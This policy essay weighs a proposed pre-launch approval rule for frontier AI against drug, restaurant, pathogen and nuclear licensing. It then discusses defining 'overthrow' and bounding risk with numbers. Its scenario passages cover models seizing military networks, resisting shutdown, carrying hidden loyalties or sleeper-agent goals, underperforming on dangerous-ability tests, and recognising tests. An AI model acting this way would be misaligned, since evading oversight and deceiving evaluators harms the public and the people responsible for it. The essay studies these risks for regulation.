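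Under the model code, an owner sends plans to the health department before building a kitchen, converting a building into one or making major changes. The plans cover the layout, equipment and intended menu, so officials can check, for example, whether a kitchen that will serve a lot of raw fish has enough refrigeration. An inspector visits before the restaurant opens to check the kitchen against the plans. If it passes, the department issues the permit.

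After licensing, New York City inspects about 24,000 restaurants at least once a year without warning, according to *Restaurant Inspection Reports as a Proxy Measure for Occupational Health and Safety*. The department can suspend the permit of a restaurant that doesn't correct serious violations. In an emergency such as a sewage leak, the code requires the owner to close at once and tell the department, without waiting for an inspector.

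A restaurant's permit covers its kitchen and practices, so a chef can sell a new dish without separate approval. The main exceptions are a few riskier methods, such as curing meat, which need specific permission because a mistake can let dangerous bacteria grow without visible signs. Under a similar AI law, a company with a permit could launch most models without separate approval and would need it only for a few dangerous kinds.

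### Whether inspection prevents illness

The best-known evidence comes from Los Angeles. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Jin and Leslie used this change to test whether the grades prevented illness. They counted hospital admissions from 1995 to 1999 for digestive illnesses that almost always come from food. They compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and food-related illnesses with other digestive illnesses, which cleaner kitchens should not affect. In 1998 food-related admissions fell by 13.3 per cent in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2 per cent elsewhere in the state. Using a statistical model,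 they estimated that compulsory grade cards reduced food-related admissions by about 20 per cent.

Restaurants had a reason to improve, since an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. But after the grade cards appeared, an unusually large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score that earned an A. Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably ignoring small violations that would have lowered a restaurant's grade from an A to a B.

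Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, introduced restaurant grades after the study was published. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of the debates it identified. The paper then re-examined that fall using hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and decades of reported illnesses.

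The longer records showed that Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the mid-1990s, mainly because of contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases were already falling before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Neighbouring Orange County did not grade its restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41 per cent in 1998, compared with 20 per cent in Los Angeles. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties and found the same apparent effect, even though those counties had not introduced grades.

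In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California, but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. The Southern California comparison is fairer because the same outbreak had affected those counties, so the 20 per cent figure is not reliable evidence for grading.

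This doesn't prove that grades are useless. Jin and Leslie counted only 309 to 431 food-related hospital admissions a year in Los Angeles, so a 20 per cent fall would mean roughly 60 to 85 fewer. A single outbreak can hide a change that small, and Ho and colleagues found that better study designs could not reliably detect even a substantial effect. *Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections, New York, New York, USA* did link that city's grades to fewer infections, though something else might have caused the decline.

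The Los Angeles dispute is also about displaying grades, since the county had been inspecting restaurants for many years before 1998. Neither study compared inspected kitchens with uninspected ones or tested whether permits prevent illness. Americans eat tens of billions of restaurant meals a year, yet researchers still can't settle how much one rule change helped. An AI authority would have far less data for measuring whether its reviews prevented catastrophes.

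### How much inspectors differ

*Restaurant Inspection Scores and Foodborne Disease* (Jones, Pavlin and colleagues, 2004) examined 167,574 inspections in Tennessee between 1993 and 2000. Individual inspectors' average scores ranged from 69 to 92. On the Los Angeles scale, a typical kitchen would have earned an A from the most generous inspector and less than a B from the strictest. Some inspectors may have had dirtier districts, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

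The scores were also poor predictors of outbreaks. Restaurants with outbreaks had about the same average score as restaurants without any, and none of the 12 most commonly cited violations was a critical safety hazard. Restaurants that scored below 60 improved by an average of 16 points at later inspections, but part of that may be chance, because a kitchen inspected on an unusually bad day will usually do better next time.

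Food inspectors can measure a refrigerator's temperature and work from a shared checklist. Independent evaluators have no comparable instrument for detecting whether an AI model would deceive its operators, so they could easily disagree more than food inspectors do.

### Laboratories and listed pathogens

Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels:

- **Level 1** is for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill.
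- **Level 2** is for germs that cause disease but pose a moderate risk to laboratory workers and the public.
- **Level 3** is for germs that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in.
- **Level 4** is for the most dangerous germs, which are often fatal and usually have no vaccine or treatment.

Each biosafety level has stricter rules for the building, equipment and staff training than the one below it. The levels come from a federal manual, which is advisory unless a regulation or funding agreement makes it binding. The United States has no general permit for level 3 or level 4 laboratories. Tegmark told Ball that risky biology requires a special facility and "some pre-approvals". That is true of much of this work, but the approvals depend on which germ a laboratory studies and who funds the work.

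Local committees do most of the reviewing. An institution that receives National Institutes of Health (NIH) money for research with genetically modified material must have a biosafety committee with at least two members from outside the institution. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval before they start. Many of the safer ones can begin as soon as the scientist notifies the committee.

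In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing these rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) would extend them to other biological hazards, including unmodified germs that cause human disease, while removing paperwork for low-risk research. The draft rules would also cover privately funded research at any institution that receives NIH money. They would not cover companies that receive none, and NIH asked the public how it might encourage such institutions to follow the rules voluntarily.

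The strictest rules apply to several dozen germs and toxins on a federal list, including those that cause anthrax and Ebola. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, an institution must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture before holding any of them. The FBI checks the people who will have access. Inspectors can examine the premises before the institution is registered and can return without notice. Registration lasts no more than three years, and a few kinds of experiment need separate federal approval.

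The program applies to companies and universities, whether or not they take federal money. It is mainly a permit system, but a few of the most worrying experiments also need approval.

### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research changes a germ in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. Scientists do it to predict how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines, but an accident could start an epidemic.

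A 2024 policy for overseeing dangerous biology research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also suspended federally funded research that might be dangerous. In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadline had passed without a new policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky virus research.

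The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy on 20 July, more than ten months late. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. If a project could produce a dangerous result, an agency can fund it only after a review confirms that it doesn't fall under the ban.

The scientist must first state in writing whether the project might fall into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. When a federal agency is considering funding the work, it sends a full assessment to a single national review body. That body should make a recommendation within 90 days, where feasible, but the agency decides.

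The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists said there was nothing to review. If an experiment unexpectedly appears to belong in the banned category, the scientist must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Offenders can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

A scientist who wants to run an experiment in the banned category has to change it so that it no longer belongs there. Promising strict containment isn't enough. Tegmark's single requirement is more permissive, since good evidence of control would satisfy it.

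### What the biology rules leave out

The main gap is privately funded research. According to the policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would also require legislation. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, though ignoring them could affect later applications. Institutions with federal funding must report their privately funded work in these categories once a year.

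Tegmark cited a Wisconsin laboratory that had worked on making bird flu spread through the air, and said the strain kills 95 per cent of people. That figure is too high, since about half of confirmed human cases of H5N1 bird flu have been fatal, and doctors probably miss many mild ones. Highly dangerous strains of bird flu are on the select agent list, so even a privately funded laboratory must register before holding them. But the July funding ban would not stop it from doing the experiment with its own money.

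The second gap is software, because the policy generally allows scientists to design a new germ on a computer and applies when they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the government would monitor AI use in hazardous biology but had not called for a ban.

The new system is due to be ready by 16 January 2027, the deadline for institutions to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review process is in place. On 17 November, the law firm Jones Day (2026) still described rules for private research as something officials would explore.

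Some microbiologists think the policy already goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy's broad definitions would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. One of the society's officers wanted the government to spend more on safe laboratories and training instead. Critics see the same problem of false rejections in drug approval, though an experiment that never happens leaves even less evidence of what it would have achieved.

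### Ball's mouth bacterium

Ball pointed out another gap when Tegmark said that no drug can go on sale until its maker has talked to the FDA. Ball said that a company called Lumina had sold an engineered bacterium that people brush onto their teeth to prevent cavities. He said that the bacterium can stay in the mouth for life and spread through kissing, and that Lumina didn't need to consult the FDA because the law treats the product as a probiotic.

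Ball was right that the product went on sale without FDA approval, but his explanation was wrong. Federal law has no separate category for probiotics. A product counts as a drug if its maker intends it to prevent or treat a disease, and tooth decay is a disease. An earlier company had asked the FDA for permission to test a related bacterium in people. The original strain is also older than CRISPR gene editing, so Ball was wrong that the inventor used it.

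The example still shows a weakness in drug law. A company can try to avoid review by carefully wording its claims about what a product is for, and the FDA then has to decide whether to challenge it. An AI law that depended on a model's stated purpose would have the same weakness. Tegmark's requirement would avoid it if the law covered every frontier model, whatever the developer claimed.

### The comparison with self-improving AI

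In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do more research. Tegmark told Ball that this was "very analogous to biological gain-of-function research" and asked why only the biological research should have binding rules.

He has a good reason for the comparison. Researchers in both fields deliberately make something more powerful before they know whether they can contain it, and if it escapes, it could spread on its own. An accident can also happen long before anyone sells a product. The Hugging Face attack began in a test environment, much as an epidemic might begin in a laboratory.

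Ball replied that every general-purpose technology helps to improve itself. People used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and neither process ran out of control. Tegmark answered that people had always been part of those processes and limited their speed. In a nuclear explosion, by contrast, one splitting atom sets off others without any human involvement.

A law could not sensibly ban all self-improvement because, as Ball's examples show, the ban would cover a programmer who uses AI to fix a bug in an AI system. Tegmark's answer suggests a narrower rule about research that runs without human decisions, but someone would have to define how much human involvement is enough. The biology policy lists seven dangerous results, and its test is whether experts would expect any of them with a "non-trivial likelihood". An AI policy would need its own list, perhaps including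 the ability to resist shutdown, and experts who could make such predictions.

A policy enforced through federal funding, like the one for biology, would also have little effect on AI companies. Universities depend heavily on federal grants, so the threat of losing them is strong, but the leading AI developers mostly use private money. The biology policy leaves out some privately funded research, and a similar policy for AI would leave out almost all frontier research. Only a law that applied regardless of funding, like the select agent rules, would close that gap.

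Biology also offers some support for Ball's view. The July policy restricts making a dangerous organism and mostly leaves the software alone, which is close to his argument for controlling physical steps such as DNA orders. Neither approach would stop a self-improving AI system from attacking computer networks.

Tegmark's comparison is therefore more convincing as a reason for caution than as a model for legislation. It also supports checking earlier than he proposed, because scientists need permission before they start a risky experiment.

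### The regimes side by side

| | What needs permission | When | On what evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Each product | Before human trials, and again before sale | Animal tests, then trials in people | The FDA |
| Restaurants | The kitchen and its operator | Before opening, with repeat inspections | Plans and what inspectors see | State or local health department |
| Select agents | The institution, the people with access and a few experiments | Before anyone holds the germ, with renewal at least every three years | Background checks, safety plans and inspections | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or Department of Agriculture |
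| Potentially dangerous gain-of-function research | Each federally funded project | Before funding | A written assessment of risks and benefits | A local committee, a national review body and the funding agency |
| Tegmark's single requirement | Each frontier model | Before launch | A quantitative case that it will not overthrow the US government | Independent experts |

The single requirement most resembles drug approval, because a company would have to convince outside experts to approve each product before selling it. But the evidence would be a written prediction, as for a risky experiment, rather than trial results.

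It has least in common with the restaurant permit, whose AI equivalent would be permission for the company to operate, followed by surprise inspections.

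## What it would mean for a model to overthrow a government

Tegmark wants developers to make a written prediction, which requires a clearly defined event. In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark said a law should ban outcomes, such as something overthrowing the US government, and that these are "very easy to define". Ball had already objected that such laws go wrong in their definitions.

Tegmark's wording varied. Early in the debate he said a company must show that its model won't "cause the overthrow" of the government. In the single requirement, the company must show that the model won't overthrow it. The two versions could cover different cases, since a model that helps a general plan a coup might cause an overthrow without carrying one out.

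Federal law makes it a crime to conspire to overthrow the government by force. This partly supports Tegmark, since courts can apply the word "overthrow". But prosecutors bring such cases against people who have already made a plan, while an approval rule would have to define an overthrow that hasn't happened and might not involve force.

### A model that acts alone

Suppose that, without anyone ordering it to, a model breaks into military networks, locks out the commanders and takes over enough armed drones to stop officials from governing. Either wording of the single requirement covers this case.

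A developer can test whether a model can break into a well-defended network, disobeys instructions or resists shutdown. But the danger also depends on how many weapons software controls. A government whose soldiers are all human would be harder for a model to overthrow than one with a largely automated army, and the developer doesn't choose which kind of army the country has. If the Pentagon bought a million autonomous drones after launch, a safety case that was sound at launch might no longer be sound.

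Ball told Tegmark that regulators seldom ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials ask a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. The equivalent for a model might be a statement that it failed to break into a copy of a military network in 500 attempts. The developer would then state its assumptions about the real network and the army. This would make the requirement more workable, but the developer would be vouching only for its model, not for those assumptions.

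### Officials and executives who want power

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses AI to seize power over a state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove the main obstacle to a coup, the need for other people's help. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse orders. The paper identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies as the most likely plotters.

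A president could insist that the army's robots obey the president above everyone else. A company's chief executive could have models trained to secretly serve him. Or a few people could keep the best hacking and planning abilities to themselves and use them against everyone else. Plotters don't need to control the whole army if the rest of it stays out of the way; ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

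One of the paper's scenarios is a coup that doesn't require robots. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it. The adviser then tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, so nobody resists.

Whether the single requirement covers these cases depends on which of Tegmark's sentences becomes law. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, titled its podcast episode with Davidson *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, using "overthrow" for coups that people lead. Tegmark wanted companies to show that they can keep a powerful system under control. A law that required only this would leave a large gap, because the person in control might be planning the coup, and a model that stays perfectly under control may be the most useful kind to a plotter.

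A developer can test whether a model refuses to help overthrow a government. Davidson and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because much of a plotter's work looks legitimate. Lobbying is legal, for example, and people who protect software also search it for flaws. Signs of a plot may appear only over many sessions. In a constitutional crisis, the model may not know whose orders are lawful. If it follows only the letter of the law, a commander could exploit a loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

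Davidson and colleagues also want the army to buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person to command enough military AI to stage a coup. Only a government can do these things, so a developer could not promise them in a safety case. A rule that applied only at launch would also not cover an executive who used an unreleased model inside the company. Davidson and colleagues expect companies to keep their models' most powerful abilities, such as weapons research, from the public.

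These are scenarios rather than forecasts. They assume AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as hacking and strategy, and the paper makes no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum replying to *AI-enabled coups* argued that a coup by people would make a takeover by AI much easier. The plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and couldn't easily use other people to keep it in check, so a model with aims of its own could take power instead. Davidson and colleagues also think that some coups might succeed only until the AI turned on their leaders. If so, a rule that ignored human plotters would leave open one route to the takeover that Tegmark fears most.

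### Looking for a hidden loyalty

A model has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users or an institution while working for someone else. This differs from the ordinary control a developer has through training a model and setting its rules. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", test models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty unnoticed, because of the technical work involved. They expected it to become much easier once AI could do that work.

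Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that a model had no secret loyalty. A model with one might act on it only after a signal that the testers don't know, and its owner could tell it to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Auditors could learn more from how the company made the model. Davidson and colleagues want them to see the model's internal workings, its training data and, ideally, the code behind both, with a detailed history of changes. The audit would also have to cover earlier models, because one with a secret loyalty could pass it on to the models it helps to build.

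Auditors could check their methods by having one team plant loyalties in copies of a model and asking a second team to find them. If the second team found 19 out of 20, the developer could say that the method usually catches loyalties like those, which is the sort of positive statement Ball prefers. But the result would be weak evidence that the method could catch a loyalty that a more capable AI had designed to escape detection.

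The developer's best case would combine such results with complete records and audits by several independent teams. Even that would show only that capable people had looked hard and found nothing. Using several suppliers would give the government some protection if the auditors were wrong, because a hidden loyalty in one company's models would affect only part of the army.

### A foreign attack and a lost election

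A foreign state could use an American model to attack the US government. Tegmark seems to want the rule to cover this, since he said that overthrow is a security threat whether a foreign power or superintelligence does it. The wording "cause the overthrow" would include such an attack, but "overthrow" might not, because the foreign state, not the model, would be doing the overthrowing.

The developer can test how much its model helps a skilled hacker, whether the model's safeguards hold and how well the model is protected from theft. It can't test the government's defences or whether the threat of retaliation would deter an attacker. Most attacks would fall well short of an overthrow. For example, a blackout across ten states could kill many people but leave the government in office.

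Elections are harder to classify, because their purpose is to let voters replace the government. Suppose 50 million voters use a chatbot, and it persuades 1 in 1,000 of them to switch from one candidate to the other. Those 50,000 voters change the margin by 100,000 votes. That would reverse a popular vote decided by 80,000 but not one decided by 5 million. The developer can find out in advance whether the model is persuasive, lies or favours a party, but not how close an election will be.

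If officials count the votes honestly and the winner can lose next time, the model has influenced an election without overthrowing the government. Secret manipulation would still be a serious harm, but it needs its own rule. It would become an overthrow if the winner used the office to end fair elections. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI wins by landslides, prosecutes opponents selectively and blames a foreign power for a cyberattack that he ordered. He then invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Persuasion is the first of several steps in this scenario, and some of the others might be legal.

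Ball warned against assuming that society will stay the same. He said that someone who saw today's AI tools five years earlier would have guessed that "elections would be over".

### When nobody gives the order

Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over work and decisions from people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this loss could become irreversible without any model or person plotting to seize power.

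They start from the reasons a state serves its citizens. Citizens vote, but the state also needs them to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff its offices. A rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, needs its citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, other states could become rentier states too. The tyranny that Ball feared was also a rentier state.

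Competition would drive the change. A company that insists on human decisions could lose business to one that lets AI decide, and governments would feel similar pressure from rival countries. Elections might continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass, how to write them and how to interpret existing ones. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, each AI system could be doing what its users asked.

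The single requirement does not cover this, because no model overthrows the government and the government does not fall on a particular day. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single agent or defining event. It concludes that much of the work to manage the risk would have to happen in society, including making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

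A developer could test whether its model gives honest advice, but that would reveal little about the overall trend. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the complexity of new laws. None of these is a property of a single model. If 40 models each made 2 per cent of a government's decisions, they would make 80 per cent in total, yet each developer could truthfully say that its model had little influence.

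*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. The criticism is reasonable, since mass unemployment could reduce demand for AI products or bring to power a government that restricts them. Ball similarly said that forecasters treat AI like a meteor and assume people will do nothing in response.

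Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one area can cause trouble in another. If the state taxed AI companies to support people without jobs, those people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. This is a good argument against relying on welfare payments alone, but it doesn't show that voters would fail to act while they still had power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

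### How a government could misuse the rule

A rule that protects the government could also protect the people running it from legitimate opposition. A model can help citizens organize a strike, investigate a minister or campaign for a president's impeachment. An official who wanted to stay in power could call any of these an attempt to overthrow the government and demand that developers block it.

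The United States has punished political speech in this way before. A 1940 law made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors used it to imprison Communist Party leaders, largely for what they taught and published, until the Supreme Court narrowed the law in 1957.

The requirement might also encourage developers to make their models obey the president, since a company could present that obedience as evidence that its model won't overthrow the government. But such a model would also obey a president who wanted to cancel an election. The law should therefore protect the constitution rather than whoever holds office, and treat officials as possible plotters.

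### A narrow definition and a broad one

Under one possible narrow definition, a model overthrows the US government if, against the instructions of everyone entitled to control it, it uses force, hacking or threats to stop the president, Congress or the courts from exercising their powers for more than 30 days. The 30-day limit is arbitrary, but the definition needs some limit to distinguish an overthrow from a brief disruption.

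A broad one might read: *A model contributes to an overthrow if it disables the constitutional means by which Americans choose, limit and replace their government, or substantially helps anyone to do so, including officials and its own developer.*

| Case | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| A model seizes control on its own | Covered | Covered |
| Officials or executives use AI to take power | Not covered if they are entitled to control the model | Covered |
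| A foreign state uses a launched model | Not covered if the model is only following the user's orders | Covered if the attack disables those constitutional means |
| A model sways an election | Not covered | Covered only if it also helps to end fair elections or the limits on power |
| Decisions pass gradually to AI | Not covered | Mostly not covered, because no single model does enough |

Neither definition covers a catastrophe that kills millions while the government survives, or a coup in another country. Extending the definitions to other countries would raise the question of whether a developer must protect a dictatorship from its own citizens.

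Tegmark is right that the narrow version of overthrow is easy to define, but that is largely because it leaves out human plotters. The broad definition includes them and is open to Ball's objection. Lawyers could argue for years over what "substantially helps" means, since a coup leader could also use a model to translate documents or write a speech.

The narrow definition also suits a safety case better, because most of the evidence would concern the model. The developer would still need assumptions about the army and its networks. Under the broad definition, it would also have to predict how presidents, generals and foreign governments might use its model. Ball said the effects that emerge as a technology interacts with society are "very hard to model in advance".

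## Whether the risk can be shown with numbers

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. His objection applies to Tegmark's requirement, because no developer can prove that its model will never overthrow a government.

Ball is right that nobody can prove a negative, but a regulator can instead ask for a bound, meaning a level that the risk very probably doesn't exceed. Ball came close to giving one when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 0.01 per cent. He later explained that without such proof "you can't say it's zero". The quantitative case that Tegmark wants would have to support a figure like that with evidence.

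### The reactor figure

Tegmark's best example was nuclear power. He said the law requires a company to calculate the risk of a meltdown and show that it is below one in 10,000 years before starting construction. That figure comes from guidance rather than law.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted safety goals in 1986 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. Under these goals, a reactor should not raise nearby residents' risk of accidental death, or their risk of dying of cancer, by more than 0.1 per cent. The following year, an advisory committee proposed that each reactor should have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage, which is less severe than a meltdown, per year of operation (NRC, 1997). The United States has nearly 100 reactors, so if each only just met that figure, the country could expect about one such accident a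 century.

Travers (2000), who then ran the NRC's operations, reminded the commissioners in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the policy was "not a regulation" and that staff should not use the goals to decide particular licences. The advisory committee wanted to make the 1 in 10,000 figure a fundamental goal, but the commissioners refused that year, according to an NRC meeting transcript.

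Tegmark chose the nuclear industry as his model for quantitative safety, but the legal standard for a reactor is written in words. It is "adequate protection" of the public, which the Atomic Energy Act doesn't clearly define. Travers explained that officials consider risk estimates alongside the plant's design, construction, maintenance and compliance with the rules.

Part 53, a rule that took effect on 29 April 2026, five months after the debate, is closer to what he described. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) explains that applicants propose their own measures of overall risk, their own targets and suitable methods of assessment. Under the older rules, risk calculations mostly supplement detailed engineering requirements. But the new route is optional, according to Perkins Coie, and Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* objects that the rule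 still sets no single standard for what counts as safe enough.

### How engineers reach such small numbers

Engineers can't watch a reactor for 10,000 years to see how often it has a serious accident, so they calculate the risk from smaller failures that they have seen many times. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the steps. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe, and estimate how often each happens. They draw an event tree, which shows what the plant's safety systems do next, and fault trees, which show the combinations of broken parts that would disable each system. They also estimate how often operators make mistakes.

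Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and the main pump and its backup each fail to start 1 time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, this sequence damages the core once in 10 million reactor-years. Analysts add up the frequencies of thousands of such sequences to get the plant's total frequency of core damage.

The pump failure rates come from records of past breakdowns. In its answers to common questions about risk assessment, the NRC accepts that reactors differ too much for one group's accident record to predict accidents in another. But pumps are similar enough for engineers to pool their records, and they update the failure rates as plants report new breakdowns.

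The world's accident record is a rough check on the result. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, several researchers divided the number of reactor accidents by the years of operation. Their estimates ranged from one accident in 10,000 reactor-years to one in 500. One count found six accidents in 15,400 reactor-years, or about one in 2,600. The NRC has reasonably objected that these reactors had very different designs, and many plants have since become safer. Still, none of the estimated rates was lower than the agency's objective.

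The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses an even smaller number for aircraft. Its regulation requires failures that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane, to be "extremely improbable". The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets this at about one in a billion for each flight hour. Engineers originally derived this figure from the accident record. Airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Engineers divided that rate among an assumed 100 possible catastrophic failures, which gave one in a billion for each.

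The aviation figure isn't legally binding either, and the FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone. The regulation also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, so a maker usually can't justify a critical part with no backup by calculating that it will almost never break.

For some equipment, the FAA doesn't ask for a probability. An emergency evacuation can happen in so many ways that the agency could not define scenarios for a calculation, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. It also accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex computer system, so it checks how rigorously the maker developed and verified the system.

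An AI developer has much less to base a risk estimate on. It can't divide a model into parts with known failure rates, like a reactor's pumps and valves, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters acting together. A new model may also have abilities that no earlier one had, whereas a new reactor uses many familiar parts. There is no record of AI takeovers to check the overall estimate against. And unlike a valve, a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

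Approval may still be possible without good risk numbers. American regulators began licensing power reactors in the 1950s, but the first comprehensive study of the reactors' risks didn't come out until 1975. Regulators relied on engineering rules and wide safety margins until the numbers were good enough to help.

### Counting clean tests

A developer could test the whole model instead of its parts. Suppose it runs *n* tests and the model never does anything forbidden. If the model's chance of failure at each use is *p*, its chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. The developer can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

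Running 30,000 tests without a failure puts an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure per use. If customers use the model a million times a day, that bound still allows for 100 failures a day.

| Clean tests | Highest likely failure rate per use | What that allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 failures a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 failures a day |
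| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 failure a day |
| About 11 trillion | 1 in 3.65 trillion | A 1 in 10,000 chance of any failure in a year |

To show by testing that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000, the developer would need roughly ten trillion tests without a failure, which would take about 30,000 years at a million tests a day. Aircraft makers would have the same problem if they relied on test flights. To show that the risk of a disaster is below one in a billion per flight hour, they would need three billion flight hours without one.

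These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. A model with 30,000 clean tests might never fail, and if it did, most failures would be minor. 100 rude answers a day might be acceptable. The calculation is a problem only for harms that must not happen even once.

The bound also depends on two assumptions that are hard to meet. The tests have to be independent, but 30,000 versions of one question might amount to little more than a single test. They also have to resemble real use, but customers will think of things the testers didn't. If either assumption fails, the true bound is weaker than the one in the table.

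### Multiplying the steps

Overthrowing a government would take many successful actions, so a developer can use the reactor engineers' method of estimating each step separately. Suppose the developer estimates a 0.1 chance that a model would ever try to seize power, a 0.01 chance that the attempt would get past the company's controls, and a 0.1 chance that the government's own defences would then fail. The product is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the reactor figure without the developer having to run trillions of tests.

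But the multiplication works only if the steps are independent. A model that can get past the company's controls is probably also unusually good at getting past the government's. If the three failures tend to happen together, the same estimates allow an overall risk as high as the smallest of the three numbers, which would be 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

The correct method is to estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a model trying to seize power has a 0.1 chance of getting past the company, and a model that gets past the company has a 0.5 chance of defeating the government's defences. Multiplying these by the 0.1 chance that the model tries to seize power gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. That is 50 times the first answer, even though the original three estimates are unchanged.

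The NRC explains that reactor analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable several parts at once. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the power for several reactors, and three of them melted down. Engineers can look for shared causes of that kind, such as pumps in the same basement. In an AI system, the most important shared cause may be the model's own ability, which engineers can't eliminate by moving equipment. The danger is greater if a company uses copies of a model to monitor one another, because they may all have the same fault.

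### The argument that a model is too weak

Numbers like these would be only part of a safety case. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could make:

- **Inability.** The model isn't capable enough to cause the catastrophe.
- **Control.** It might be capable enough, but the measures around it would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** It could cause the catastrophe, but it would behave as its developers intend.
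- **Deference.** Credible AI advisers judge that it is safe.

The inability argument is the easiest to check, because testers can ask the model to do a task and see whether it fails. If it can't find a serious flaw in a well-defended network, nobody needs to settle whether it would try to attack one. This is also the argument that fits Ball's preference for positive statements about what a product does.

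Even so, it rules out less than it seems to. Suppose a model fails in all 500 attempts to break into a copy of a military network. By the same rule, its chance of success could still be as high as 0.6 per cent per attempt, so an attacker who tried 1,000 times might succeed about six times. The testers might also have used the model badly. Someone with better software tools, more computing power or better prompts could succeed with the same model a few months after launch.

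The argument also works only for a limited time. Each generation of models can do more than the last, so a developer has to repeat the tests for every new model, and at some point a model will show the dangerous ability they test for. Anthropic had partly reached that point when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. A developer in that position must argue that its controls would hold or that the model would not misbehave. Both claims are much harder to test, and the developer would have to rely on them just when the danger had become real. Tegmark's single requirement would therefore be easiest to meet for the least dangerous models.

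*Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025) tried to put a number on how confident people should be in an argument that an AI model is unable to carry out cyberattacks. The researchers found this difficult, but the attempt helped them improve the argument.

### Models that recognise tests

Passing a safety test is good evidence that a model is safe only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Several groups have measured how often models can distinguish tests from real use.

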